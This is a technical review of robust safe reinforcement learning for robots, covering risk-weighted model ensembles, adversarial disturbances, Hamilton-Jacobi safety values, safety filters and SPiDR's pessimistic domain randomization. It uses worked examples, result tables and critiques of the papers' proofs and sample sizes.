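If the limit were 13, the average of the worst two would satisfy it, but the worst case would not. This tail average, or conditional value at risk, is also less sensitive to one extreme model. If the highest estimate rose from 16 to 36, the worst case would rise by 20 and the tail average by 10. If we sampled a thousand models, the worst case would probably be higher still, while the average of the worst fifth would settle near a fixed value.

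The main experiments use the Wang transform, which gives every model some weight. It sorts the n estimates from worst to best and gives the i-th one the weight g(i/n) − g((i−1)/n), where g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger η moves more weight to the worse models. With ten models and η = 0.75, the worst gets a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.10.

Queeney and Benosman prove that their problem is equivalent to a worst-case problem in which an adversary may reweight the models within limits. For the average of the worst fifth, the adversary can multiply a model's probability by at most five. In the example, it would raise the probabilities of the two worst models from 0.1 to 0.5 each, which gives (16 + 8)/2 = 12. RAMU therefore solves a kind of RCMDP with a milder worst case. The equivalence removes the inner search, since sorting a few numbers is enough, but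 it doesn't remove the duality gap or the computational hardness of the general problem.

The agent creates virtual alternatives to a real step without a second simulator. It records the move from one state to the next and changes each coordinate of that move by a random percentage. The experiments used five alternatives with changes of up to 20%, or 10% on average. If a robot moved 1 cm, the alternatives would lie between 0.8 and 1.2 cm. A coordinate that did not change in the real step also stays fixed in the virtual ones, so the alternatives don't cover a push that moves a motionless part.

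### Moving the next state to a worse place

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the strict worst case but simplifies the search for it. Its uncertainty set limits the optimal transport cost, which generalizes the Wasserstein distance by letting the designer choose the cost of moving probability from one next state to another.

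Under continuity conditions, the worst kernel in this set provably moves each nominal next state to a particular worse one. The algorithm can therefore search for a function that shifts states, with a limit on the average shift, instead of searching over probability distributions. This also works for deterministic simulators, where a KL set of any size contains only the nominal model.

Two small neural networks learn the shifts, one to lower the estimated return and the other to raise the estimated cost. The search is still adversarial, but it changes only the virtual next states used to train the critics, so the agent never experiences the disturbances. The guarantee no longer holds if either network misses the most harmful shift.

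### What the simulated robots did

The two papers used the same five tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged and a four-legged robot each walk and run. The safety limit was 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The researchers trained five policies per task, then varied the pole's length by up to 25%, the two-legged robot's torso length from one third to five thirds of its normal value, and the four-legged robot's torso density by up to 50%.

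All the methods used CRPO, the algorithm that RRPO extends, for their policy updates. In the table, "safe" is the share of tests in which a policy stayed within its limit. Return and cost are relative to CRPO without robust training.

| Method | Safe | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, plain average over models | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
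| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary controls 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary controls 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Domain randomization, tested property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, another property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Most of RAMU's improvement came from simply training on varied transitions, which raised the safe share from 51% to 74%. Weighting the bad models more heavily added another six points. Optimal transport perturbations were safer still, although they averaged 2% in size, compared with 10% for RAMU. A small disturbance in the most harmful direction evidently gave more protection than a larger random one. Queeney and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two methods in safety, but not in return.

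Agents trained with the stronger adversary were about as safe as those trained with optimal transport perturbations, but the adversary lowered the return and caused the highest costs during training because it interfered with the agent's real actions. Domain randomization, which trains on simulators with randomly varied properties, earned the most reward when it varied the same property as the test, but was barely safer than the baseline when it varied a different one.

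The good returns partly reflect how Queeney and Benosman chose the constraints. For each task they tried four constraint levels and kept the strictest one at which the baseline lost little or no reward in the training environment. Results may be worse on tasks where safety and reward conflict more strongly. Even the optimal transport method failed in 13% of tests. This is consistent with its theorem, because a walker with a third of its normal torso length has not been shown to belong to the uncertainty set, and the neural networks only approximate the worst case within that set.

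Queeney and colleagues also replaced CRPO with a Lagrangian update. With optimal transport perturbations, the share of safe results in the altered environments rose from 87% to 92%, but the policy was safe in the nominal environment for 91% of training time, down from 98%. The Lagrange multiplier adjusts slowly, so the agent can remain unsafe for a while before the penalty takes effect, whereas CRPO starts reducing cost as soon as it detects a violation.

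## Dual robustness: one policy trained against two adversaries

The simulated robots in the last section could spend 100 of every 1,000 steps in unsafe states and still count as safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the constraint to hold at every step. It trains one policy against two adversaries, one trying to make the agent violate its constraint and the other trying to reduce its reward. A policy that withstands both has dual robustness, which is unrelated to Lagrangian duality.

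Model uncertainty enters the problem as a disturbance. The next state is f(x, u, a), where x is the current state, u is the agent's action and a is the disturbance, which can take any value within fixed bounds at every step. The disturbance can represent a gust of wind or an error in the model. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives unmodeled friction as an example. Because the disturbance can change at every step, the guarantee is conservative in the same way as with rectangular uncertainty sets.

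### Safe now, but unable to stop

Suppose a car is 2 m from a wall and moving at 2 m per step. In each step, the brakes lower the speed by 1 m per step, and then the car moves. It travels 1 m in the first step and stops in the second, 1 m short of the wall. If ice halves the braking, the car needs 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3 m to stop, so it hits the wall.

| Speed (m per step) | Stopping distance, full braking | Stopping distance, halved braking |
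|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 1 m | 3 m |
| 3 | 3 m | 7.5 m |
| 4 | 6 m | 14 m |

A car can stay safe with or without ice if its distance to the wall is at least the figure in the last column. The states that meet this condition form the car's robust invariant set. The car at 2 m satisfies its constraint now and could stop on a dry road, but it is outside the set. The set depends on the bound on the disturbance, so if ice could remove all braking, only parked cars would belong to it.

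### Scoring a run by its worst moment

Li and colleagues find this set using a safety value. Let h(x) be a margin that is negative exactly when the state x violates the constraint. With several constraints, h is the smallest of their margins. The safety value of a run is the lowest margin along it. For the braking car, h is the distance to the wall, counted as negative past the wall, and the safety value is 1 on a dry road and −1 on ice.

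The best safety value that the agent can guarantee from a state satisfies the recursion

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over a of V(f(x, u, a)) }.

A state is in the maximal robust invariant set exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. On ice, the car's margins are 2, 0.5, −0.5 and finally −1. The recursion works backwards and gives every earlier state, including the start, a value of −1. Good steps can't make up for bad ones as they can in a return, because V takes the minimum margin instead of adding up rewards.

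The recursion comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that treats safety as a game between a controller and a disturbance. Its classical methods compute V on a grid of states. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts their practical limit at five or six state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables need 10¹² points, and the four-legged robot in the paper's experiment has 36 variables.

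Fisac and colleagues adapted the safety value to reinforcement learning in 2019, and Yu and colleagues used it as a constraint on a reward-seeking policy in 2022. Neither method included disturbances. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trained an agent together with an adversary, but the adversary tried only to lower the agent's reward. Li and colleagues combined the two lines of work.

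A learner can't use the recursion as it stands, because the solution isn't unique. For a car parked 1 m from the wall it reads V = min{1, V}, which any number up to 1 satisfies. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γₕ:

V(x) = (1 − γₕ) h(x) + γₕ min{ h(x), max over u of min over a of V(f(x, u, a)) }.

The equation for the parked car now has only one solution, V = 1, and repeated updates converge to it. But any error in the discounted value overstates safety. Suppose the margin is 1 for 100 steps and then falls permanently to −1, whatever the agent does. The true safety value is −1, but with γₕ = 0.99 the discounted value is about 0.27, so the state counts as safe. Li and colleagues prove that the error vanishes as γₕ approaches 1, and from then on they assume that γₕ is close enough to 1.

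### Dual policy iteration

The algorithm keeps two policies. The safety policy pursues only the highest safety value, and the task policy pursues reward where that is safe. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the worst-case safety value of the current safety policy.
2. In every state, switch the safety policy to the action with the highest worst-case safety value. Steps 1 and 2 may run several times before the next step.
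3. Compute the worst-case return of the task policy.
4. Inside the current robust invariant set, give the task policy the action probabilities with the highest worst-case return, using only actions that keep the agent in the set under every disturbance. Outside the set, copy the safety policy.

If the car's safety policy never brakes at first, the first set contains only cars slow enough to stop in one braking step. Later rounds add faster cars, and the set never shrinks.

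Suppose the task policy earns reward for speed. With the full set from the table, a car moving at 2 m per step, 5 m from the wall, may keep its speed for one more step because it will then be 3 m away and can still stop on ice. At 4 m it must brake. At 2 m it is outside the set, so it copies the safety policy and brakes as hard as it can. It may still avoid a crash there, since the road may be dry.

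Li and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the safety values converge to the solution of the discounted recursion and the task policy converges to one with the best worst-case return among policies that stay in the maximal robust invariant set. The theorem covers games with finitely many states, actions and disturbances, in which x, u and a determine the next state. It also requires at least one state from which permanent safety is possible. It does not cover disturbances stronger than the assumed bound or specify how many rounds are needed.

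The printed task-policy steps also need a correction. In step 3, the adversary chooses the disturbance after seeing the action drawn from the policy, whereas in step 4 it chooses before the action is drawn. Suppose there are two possible disturbances. A cautious action earns 0.4 under either, "left" earns 1 under the first and 0 under the second, and "right" earns the reverse. If the adversary chooses first, tossing a coin between left and right guarantees an expected 0.5, so step 4 prefers the coin toss to the cautious action. Step 3 then values the coin toss at 0, because the adversary can respond to each outcome. The value has fallen from 0.4 to 0, but the proof requires that it never fall. The proof works if both steps use the same order of moves, so the error looks repairable.

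### Why this problem is easier than an RCMDP

The NP-hardness result for RCMDPs does not apply here. A limit on total cost ties the agent's choices in different states together, because cost incurred in one state leaves less of the limit for the others. Once the safety values are known, a stepwise constraint reduces to a list of permitted actions in each state, leaving an unconstrained game that dynamic programming can solve. The two worst cases also no longer conflict, because the safety adversary determines which actions are permitted and the performance adversary determines which of them is best. The exact algorithm needs no Lagrange multiplier and has no duality gap.

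Cumulative limits don't fit this form directly. To handle an energy budget, for example, the designer would have to add the energy used so far to the state, which makes the problem larger.

### The neural version

Dually robust actor-critic (DRAC) replaces the tables with neural networks. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control that encourages varied actions. DRAC trains a task policy, a safety policy, an adversary for each policy, two critics that estimate return, and a third that estimates the safety value. During data collection, the task policy acts and a randomly chosen adversary supplies the disturbance.

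The task policy maximizes the estimated return plus λ(x) times the estimated safety value of its action. The multiplier λ(x) is a network that takes the state as input, because there is one constraint per state. Inside the estimated invariant set, λ(x) should rise when the task policy's action looks unsafe and fall otherwise. Outside the set, training pulls λ(x) towards a large maximum so that safety outweighs reward. The printed pseudocode has the wrong sign in the multiplier update, so following it literally would raise λ(x) in safe states and push it away from the maximum in unsafe ones.

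The convergence theorem does not apply to DRAC. DRAC estimates its safety values and caps its multiplier, and its loss averages over sampled states and actions, whereas the theorem requires every action the policy might take to be safe.

DRAC's check of the task policy has a further gap. The safety adversary learns the worst disturbance for the *safety* policy's action, but DRAC uses the same disturbance to judge the *task* policy's action. Suppose a robot has to go around a post and the safety policy steers left. The most dangerous gust then blows right, into the post. If the task policy steers right, that gust pushes the robot away from the post, and the dangerous gust is one that blows left. DRAC doesn't test the action against that gust, so it can pass an action that isn't safe.

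### Three simulated tasks

Li and colleagues tested DRAC on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker.

| Task | Goal | Constraint | Agent's inputs | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Reach a target quickly | Pole angle within ±0.2 | One force, ±1 | One force, ±0.5 |
| RacingCar | Follow a track edge quickly and accurately | Stay between two boundaries | Two inputs, ±1 | Two inputs, ±0.25 |
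| Walker2D | Go far with little effort | Torso angle within ±0.25, height 1.0–1.8 | Six joint torques | Six forces on torso and feet, no bound stated |

Every agent was evaluated without an adversary, against DRAC's safety adversary, and against its performance adversary. Episodes continued after a violation. The two agents without an explicit safety constraint received a reward bonus for staying safe.

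| Agent | How it handles safety | Adversary in training | Safe without attack | Safe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Rew | Reward bonus | None | No | No |
| RSAC-Rew | Reward bonus | Performance (RARL) | No | No |
| SAC-Lag | Lagrange multiplier | None | Yes | No |
| RAC | Safety value | None | Yes | No |
| SAC-RIS | Robust safety value | Safety | Yes | Yes |
| DRAC | Robust safety value | Both | Yes | Yes |

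RAC, the method of Yu and colleagues, already constrains the safety value, so its failure under attack is good evidence that the value has to account for disturbances. SAC-RIS, which is DRAC without the performance adversary, stayed safe under performance attacks even though it hadn't been trained against them. The theory predicts this, because no permitted disturbance can force an agent out of a robust invariant set, whether it targets safety or performance. DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS. It also earned more than SAC-Lag and RAC without attacks, which is relevant to whether robustness reduces reward. The paper shows all these results as training curves over five runs, without a table of final values.

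A companion paper, *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023), uses only the safety adversary and also reports zero violations against learned disturbances on classic control tasks.

### Who trained the attackers

Both attackers used in the evaluation came from DRAC's own training. Attackers tailored to the other agents would probably have done more damage, so those agents' failures are good evidence that they are vulnerable. DRAC's lack of failures is weaker evidence of robustness, because DRAC had trained against the same attackers, and its safety adversary had learned to exploit the safety policy rather than the task policy being tested.

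A stricter test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) runs this test, but only for reward. One new adversary may still not be enough. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which studies attacks on an agent's observations, warns that an agent can look robust merely because the hyperparameters were poorly tuned.

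The MAGICS experiments include such a cross-check. On a simulated runner, a baseline controller earned 409 on average against the adversary it had trained with and 361 against the one from MAGICS. The difference is small compared with the variation between games, but it is in the expected direction.

### Learning safety separately from the task

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trained a controller and a disturbance against each other at about the same time as Li and colleagues, but only for safety. A separate program pursues the task, and a safety filter checks each action it proposes. The filter simulates taking that action and then following the learned safety controller, which the ISAACS poster calls "untrusted". It computes how far disturbances could push the robot off the simulated path and checks that whole region for collisions. DRAC has no such check while it runs.

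MAGICS, a successor to ISAACS, lets the disturbance learn faster than the controller, so the controller always faces a nearly up-to-date attack. Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that training converges, but only if it starts close enough to a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain from a small change.

In another test, a person tugged from different angles at a real four-legged robot running either the MAGICS or the ISAACS controller. Both controllers had trained in simulation with pulls of up to 50 newtons. With MAGICS the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds, through a peak of more than 120 newtons, whereas with ISAACS it failed under a lower peak. The person didn't pull the same way both times, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. There was also no theoretical guarantee of success against forces above the 50-newton training limit.

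*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap in DRAC's check. A disturbance trained against one controller need not be the worst for the other actions a filter considers, so the method trains a new disturbance against many controllers and lets it react to the proposed action. The paper's filter also intervenes earlier than a simple filter, which passes every action until the worst-case safety value would turn negative and then switches to the safety controller. The new filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one among those that preserve a set share of the current safety value.

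In simulation, a four-legged robot subjected to pushes of up to 50 newtons stayed safe in all 50 trials with the new filter, in 38% of trials with the simple filter and in 16% with no filter. The pushes came from the same disturbance policy that the new filter used to predict the worst push, so this attack was not independent either.

Oh and colleagues could check their method more rigorously on a pendulum because it has only two state variables. The learned safe set nearly matched the exact one computed on a grid. They then computed the worst disturbance numerically for each filter and ran 20 trials from near the edge of its safe set. The learned filter passed every trial, but so did a heuristic filter that is not valid for the problem, so passing these trials is not enough to show that a filter is sound.

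### A robot against a human opponent

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of dual robustness on hardware. A four-legged robot plays a game against a person on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. The attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out, and the defender tries to stop it. The robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, so its opponent can threaten both its safety and its success.

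The method, S2C, first trains a safety filter with MAGICS, then trains the task policy with the filter on, and keeps it on afterwards. Li and colleagues had advised against learning safety first in the neural setting, because the safety critic and the task policy would then learn from different data. Wu and colleagues argue that learning safety and the task together makes training harder and leaves weaknesses an opponent can exploit. They did not compare their method with DRAC, nor did Oh and colleagues or Wang, Hu and colleagues, so the disagreement remains open.

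Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the separation with perfect filters, which leave safe actions unchanged and always replace unsafe ones with safe ones. If neither player can do better by changing its task policy in the filtered game, neither can do better by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The effect of imperfect filters, such as theirs, is an open question. In simulation, S2C avoided violations in 90.0% of games when both sides had the same goal and in 87.9% of attack-and-defence games.

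The simulations also show why the policy has to train with the filter. When the researchers added the filter to an agent already trained with a Lagrange multiplier, the share of safe games in the symmetric version rose from 69.1% to 91.5%, but the agent won 44.6% of its games, compared with 76.5% for S2C. In the attack-and-defence version, they added the filter to an agent trained with early termination, which ends an episode at the first violation. Its win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, while the share of safe games stayed at about 69%.

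For the hardware trials, a person played ten rounds against each method in each role. The baselines had no filter.

| Method | Attacking: scored | Attacking: safe | Defending: held out | Defending: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reward penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

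None of the policies had trained against a person, so the human opponent was more independent than DRAC's attackers. With ten rounds per role, S2C's lead over early termination could easily be chance, but its lead over the Lagrangian agent when attacking is harder to dismiss. The person reached higher speeds against S2C than against any other method, so S2C did not have easier rounds. CPO had a perfect safety record as a defender because it wandered across the field without contesting the attacker. S2C committed violations in three of its 20 rounds, although in theory a robust invariant set guarantees none.

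Other hardware tests leave out the adversary. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot jumps across a gap with a filter that requires it to reach the far side and remain safe after landing. With a filter that only required it to reach the far side, the robot often got across but was liable to fall on landing. In simulation, an adversary pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons of force, but the real robot made the jump without these pushes.

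## Pessimistic domain randomization on real robots

Most robotics teams prepare for an inaccurate simulator by using domain randomization rather than training an adversary. They train one policy in many simulators with randomly chosen masses, frictions and motor strengths. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps this procedure and adds a penalty wherever the simulators' predictions of what happens next differ. It aims to keep the policy's expected cost within the limit the first time the policy runs on a real robot, and it reports tests on a model race car and a four-legged robot.

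### What an average over simulators hides

Domain randomization maximizes the average return over the sampled simulators while keeping the average cost at or below a limit b. With b = 1, a policy with cost 0 in nine simulators and 10 in the tenth meets the limit. If the real robot behaves like the tenth simulator, its cost is ten times the limit.

The simulators may also share an error, which no amount of averaging reveals. As and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes one choice and then stays forever in either a costly state or a harmless one. The costly state has a cost of 1 per step but also earns the only reward. With γ = 0.9, a simulation error of 0.1 in the transition probabilities and a cost limit of 5.4, the numbers are:

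| Action | Chance of costly state, simulated | Chance of costly state, real | Cost, simulated | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Domain randomization picks A, which earns more and just meets the limit in simulation. Only B is safe in reality.

Wider randomization doesn't necessarily help. When As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy still broke its limit in the test environment. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that even methods that adjust the ranges during training adapt only to the parameters the designer chose to vary. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), very wide ranges can also hurt performance because they may include scenarios no policy can solve.

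### Turning disagreement into a cost

SPiDR starts from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average of D(s, a).

D(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. L limits how fast the expected remaining cost changes from one state to another, so a distance of D between the two distributions changes the expected remaining cost by at most L × D. The average of D is over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation.

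An agent can therefore protect itself by adding γL × D(s, a) to the cost of each step, using the largest D over all simulators. In the example, the remaining cost is 10 in the costly state and 0 in the harmless one, and the two states are one unit apart, so L = 10 and the penalty is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9. The penalized costs of A and B are then 6.3 and 5.4, which match the real costs, and the agent chooses B.

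The penalty printed in the paper has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), apparently because the derivation treats an average over visit frequencies as a discounted sum. The mistake makes the constraint more cautious, but at γ = 0.99 the penalty is 100 times too large. In the example, it would raise the cost of B to 13.5, and no policy would be permitted.

The mistake has little practical effect, because nobody can compute D without knowing the real dynamics. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among n simulators. It tries the same action from the same state in each one, computes the variance of every component of the next state, and adds the variances to get v(s, a). The training cost becomes

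c(s, a) + λ v(s, a),

where λ is a fixed weight chosen by the designer, not a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose four simulators predict that a car will be moving at 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2 m/s after it brakes hard. The variance is 0.025, so with λ = 40 the penalty is 1. If the predictions after gentle braking are 1.98, 1.99, 2.01 and 2.02 m/s, the penalty is 0.01. The agent learns to brake early and gently because the simulators' predictions differ less when it does.

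The change to an ordinary training program is small:

1. Draw a batch of simulators in which to run the policy, and n further simulators for each one.
2. At every step, let the policy act in its own simulator, and simulate the same action from the same state in the n others.
3. Compute v from their predictions, record c + λv as the cost of the step, and continue from the state that the policy's own simulator produced.
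4. Train on the recorded steps with any method for CMDPs.

As and colleagues used CRPO and Lagrangian methods, among others. In three simulated tasks, the policies stayed within their limits with n = 8 or more. The extra simulation runs in parallel on a graphics processor, so training took only slightly longer than with plain domain randomization for n up to 32.

SPiDR penalizes disagreement among simulators whether or not it is dangerous. If the simulators predict different speeds for a robot on an empty field, SPiDR still penalizes the robot for moving there. The risk measures in RAMU instead give more weight to models with a high remaining cost.

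### What the theorems assume

As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the limit with the ideal penalty, based on the true D, also meets it in the real world. The proof assumes that D is finite and that the remaining cost changes gradually from state to state. There must also be a policy that satisfies the tightened limit. The theorem doesn't cover how much return is lost by tightening the limit.

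The second assumption does not strictly hold in the paper's robot experiments. On the four-legged robot, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint angle crosses a threshold. Two almost identical states can therefore have clearly different remaining costs, so no finite L exists.

A further theorem connects D to the variance that SPiDR actually computes. For a given state and action, with probability at least 1 − α,

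largest D ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

The theorem assumes that the real dynamics and every individual simulator lie within a KL divergence of ε from the average simulator. As with any KL set, this excludes real outcomes that the simulators never produce. The theorem also requires a bounded state space and a minimum spread among the predictions. The minimum spread ensures that a large enough λ makes λv cover all four terms, but the designer can't calculate that λ because ε is unknown.

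The formula would not help much even if ε were known. With 100 states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof make the third term about ten times the largest distance between any two states, but D can't exceed that distance. The constants grow with the number of states, so the bound is infinite for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

The two-action example shows why the minimum spread matters. Its simulators are all identical, so v is positive only because the transitions are random. The variance is 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, so the penalty is slightly higher for B, the safe action. Only λ = 3.6 gives the right answer. A smaller value lets the agent choose A some of the time, and a larger one rules out every policy. The example is extreme because B is exactly at the limit. But if the simulators were identical and deterministic, v would be zero however wrong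 they were, and no λ would help.

### Choosing the penalty on the robot

The designer has to choose the parameter ranges, n, and λ. To choose λ, As and colleagues first measure the typical size of v in simulation and select a range of λ values for which the penalty is about as large as the cost. They then test the largest value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They tried λ = 0, 45, 55, 60, and 65 on the race car, and 45 met the limit with a good return. In a simulated cart-pole task, λ = 0.6 was enough for every range of motor strengths they tested, so a good value for one system is a poor guide to the right value for another.

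If the first λ is large enough, the first deployment is safe and the designer uses the real data only to recover performance. But the measured cost is an average over a few runs, so a designer who keeps lowering λ until the policy barely meets the limit may select one that passed partly by luck. The designer should confirm the final choice with new trials. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead uses policies trained with SPiDR as a safe starting point for further learning.

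### Six simulated transfers

Before the robot trials, As and colleagues trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another. The test environments differed in ways the training had not covered.

| Task | Constraint | Varied in training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Cart position | Motor strength | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Joint speed | Motor strength | Torso length |
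| Four-legged runner | Joint angles | Lift and extension motors | Torso density, friction, yaw motors |
| Humanoid | Joint angles | Hip motors | Friction, knee motors |
| Point robot | Collisions, hazard zones | Motor strength | Damping, mass |
| Race car | Collisions, leaving the arena | Throttle parameter | Tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

Averaged over five training runs, SPiDR met the limit in all six tasks, while plain domain randomization and training in a single simulator did not. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks. On the race car, SPiDR was the only method that met the limit, and it also earned much more reward than RAMU. The race car is the most informative of the six tests because its test environment used different equations of motion, not just different parameter values.

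These results are average costs over the test settings, so they do not show that the limit held in the worst setting. Some of the training ranges were also narrow. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), which proposes a competing method, calls the randomization for the point robot very limited and argues that SPiDR's penalty can become too conservative when the ranges are wide.

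### A race car and a four-legged robot

The real race car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The safety cost of a collision equaled the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for less than a crash. The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands for speed and turning. Each step added 1 to its safety cost if any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other.

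| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials | 5 | 10 per policy |
| SPiDR | Within the limit | Within the limit, no falls |
| Domain randomization | Far above the limit, lower return than SPiDR | Far above the limit, return similar to SPiDR |
| RAMU | – | Followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials |
| Lower cost limit in simulation | Above the limit | – |

As and colleagues plot the real costs and returns but do not list the values. Domain randomization had met both limits in simulation. On the race car, it also did worse than SPiDR at the task, because it drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of return compared with simulation, so an engineer who checked only how well the robot walked would have missed the violations. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes the same danger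 for robot arms, which may still place objects accurately on real hardware while exceeding their force limits.

The Go1 result also held when As and colleagues replaced SAC with PPO, another standard learning algorithm. SPiDR again met the limit on the robot, while domain randomization met it only in simulation.

The comparison with RAMU provides little evidence about risk measures. RAMU trained in a single simulator, and As and colleagues believe it fell mainly for that reason. They did not test RAMU with domain randomization.

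Simply lowering the cost limit during training, to 7.5 and then to 0, reduced the race car's real cost, but not enough. At a limit of 0, the Lagrangian method failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation. A lower limit is also equally strict everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty is highest where the simulators disagree most.

### What five or ten trials can show

If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Five successes in a row are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 45%, and ten successes with up to 26%. To show at the same confidence that failures occur less than 1% of the time, a researcher would need 299 trials without one.

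SPiDR limits the average cost, and an estimate of that average from a few trials can also be wrong. Suppose a car crashes in one run out of twenty, and each crash has a cost of 100. Crashes then add 5 to the expected cost, but there is a 77% chance that five trials include no crash.

The trials are better evidence against domain randomization than for SPiDR's safety, since a large violation on a real robot is enough to refute a claim of safe transfer. They show that SPiDR's penalty made a difference under the tested conditions. More trials would make the estimate for those conditions more precise, but would still use the same robot on the same floor. To look for a worst case, the researchers would need to test harder conditions, such as a heavier load or a slippery surface.

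The theorem doesn't fill this gap. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) points out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy in its actual environment.

### Noise in the actions instead of the simulator

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the agent keep learning after the transfer. They first train a "guide" in a safe environment, with a cost limit and a bonus for moving around but no task. During training they disturb its actions with random noise or an adversary, or reward it for varied behaviour, so that it learns to cope with changes in dynamics. A second agent, the "student", then learns the real task in the new environment. In each episode, the student acts until the first cost occurs, and then the guide takes over.

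They prove that for some distance δ, a guide that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the training environment is also safe under all dynamics that may occur in the new one. The proof sets δ to the largest distance between the training dynamics and the possible new dynamics, so the conclusion follows almost by definition. The theorem does not specify how much action noise makes the guide safe within a given δ. It also applies only when the guide acts alone, but the student controls the robot first and may bring it into a state from which the guide can't recover.

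Zubia and colleagues tested the guides in simulation on 64 combinations of mass and friction, with each varied from 0.5 to 1.5 times its training value. The table gives the highest cost over these combinations for guides trained with random action noise.

| Share of noise in the action | Task 1 (limit 5) | Task 2 (limit 8) | Task 3 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
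| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

Two guides met the limit in the first task, and none did in the other two. Neither the adversary nor the bonus for varied behaviour produced a guide that met a limit in its worst case. More noise did not consistently make the guides safer, but Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained only one batch, so the differences between noise levels may be due to chance.

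A safe guide does not always train a student well. A guide that never moves, for example, is safe almost everywhere but teaches the student nothing. One guide was robust on its own, but its students were very unsafe early in training in the worst environments. In another test, with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, a student using the guide trained on 29% noise was safe almost from the beginning, while a student using an ordinary guide was not.

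### When a lower-level controller follows the policy

Many robots use a policy to issue commands and a controller to carry them out. For example, a drone's policy may command a certain tilt, and a simple controller adjusts the rotors to reach it. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) analyse policies trained on a simplified model in which the drone reaches every commanded tilt instantly. They study the probability that the drone, with its full dynamics, stays in a safe region at every step up to a time T. Staying safe at every step is a stricter requirement than SPiDR's limit on average cost.

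Their bound is

probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

The symbols have new meanings here:

- δ is the failure probability allowed in the simplified model.
- e₀ is the expected difference between the actual and the commanded tilt at the start.
- α is the fraction of the tilt error that remains after one step, and β is the error added per unit of change in the command.
- D limits the total expected change in the commands over the whole flight.
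- L measures how strongly a tilt error changes the probabilities of the drone's next position and speed.

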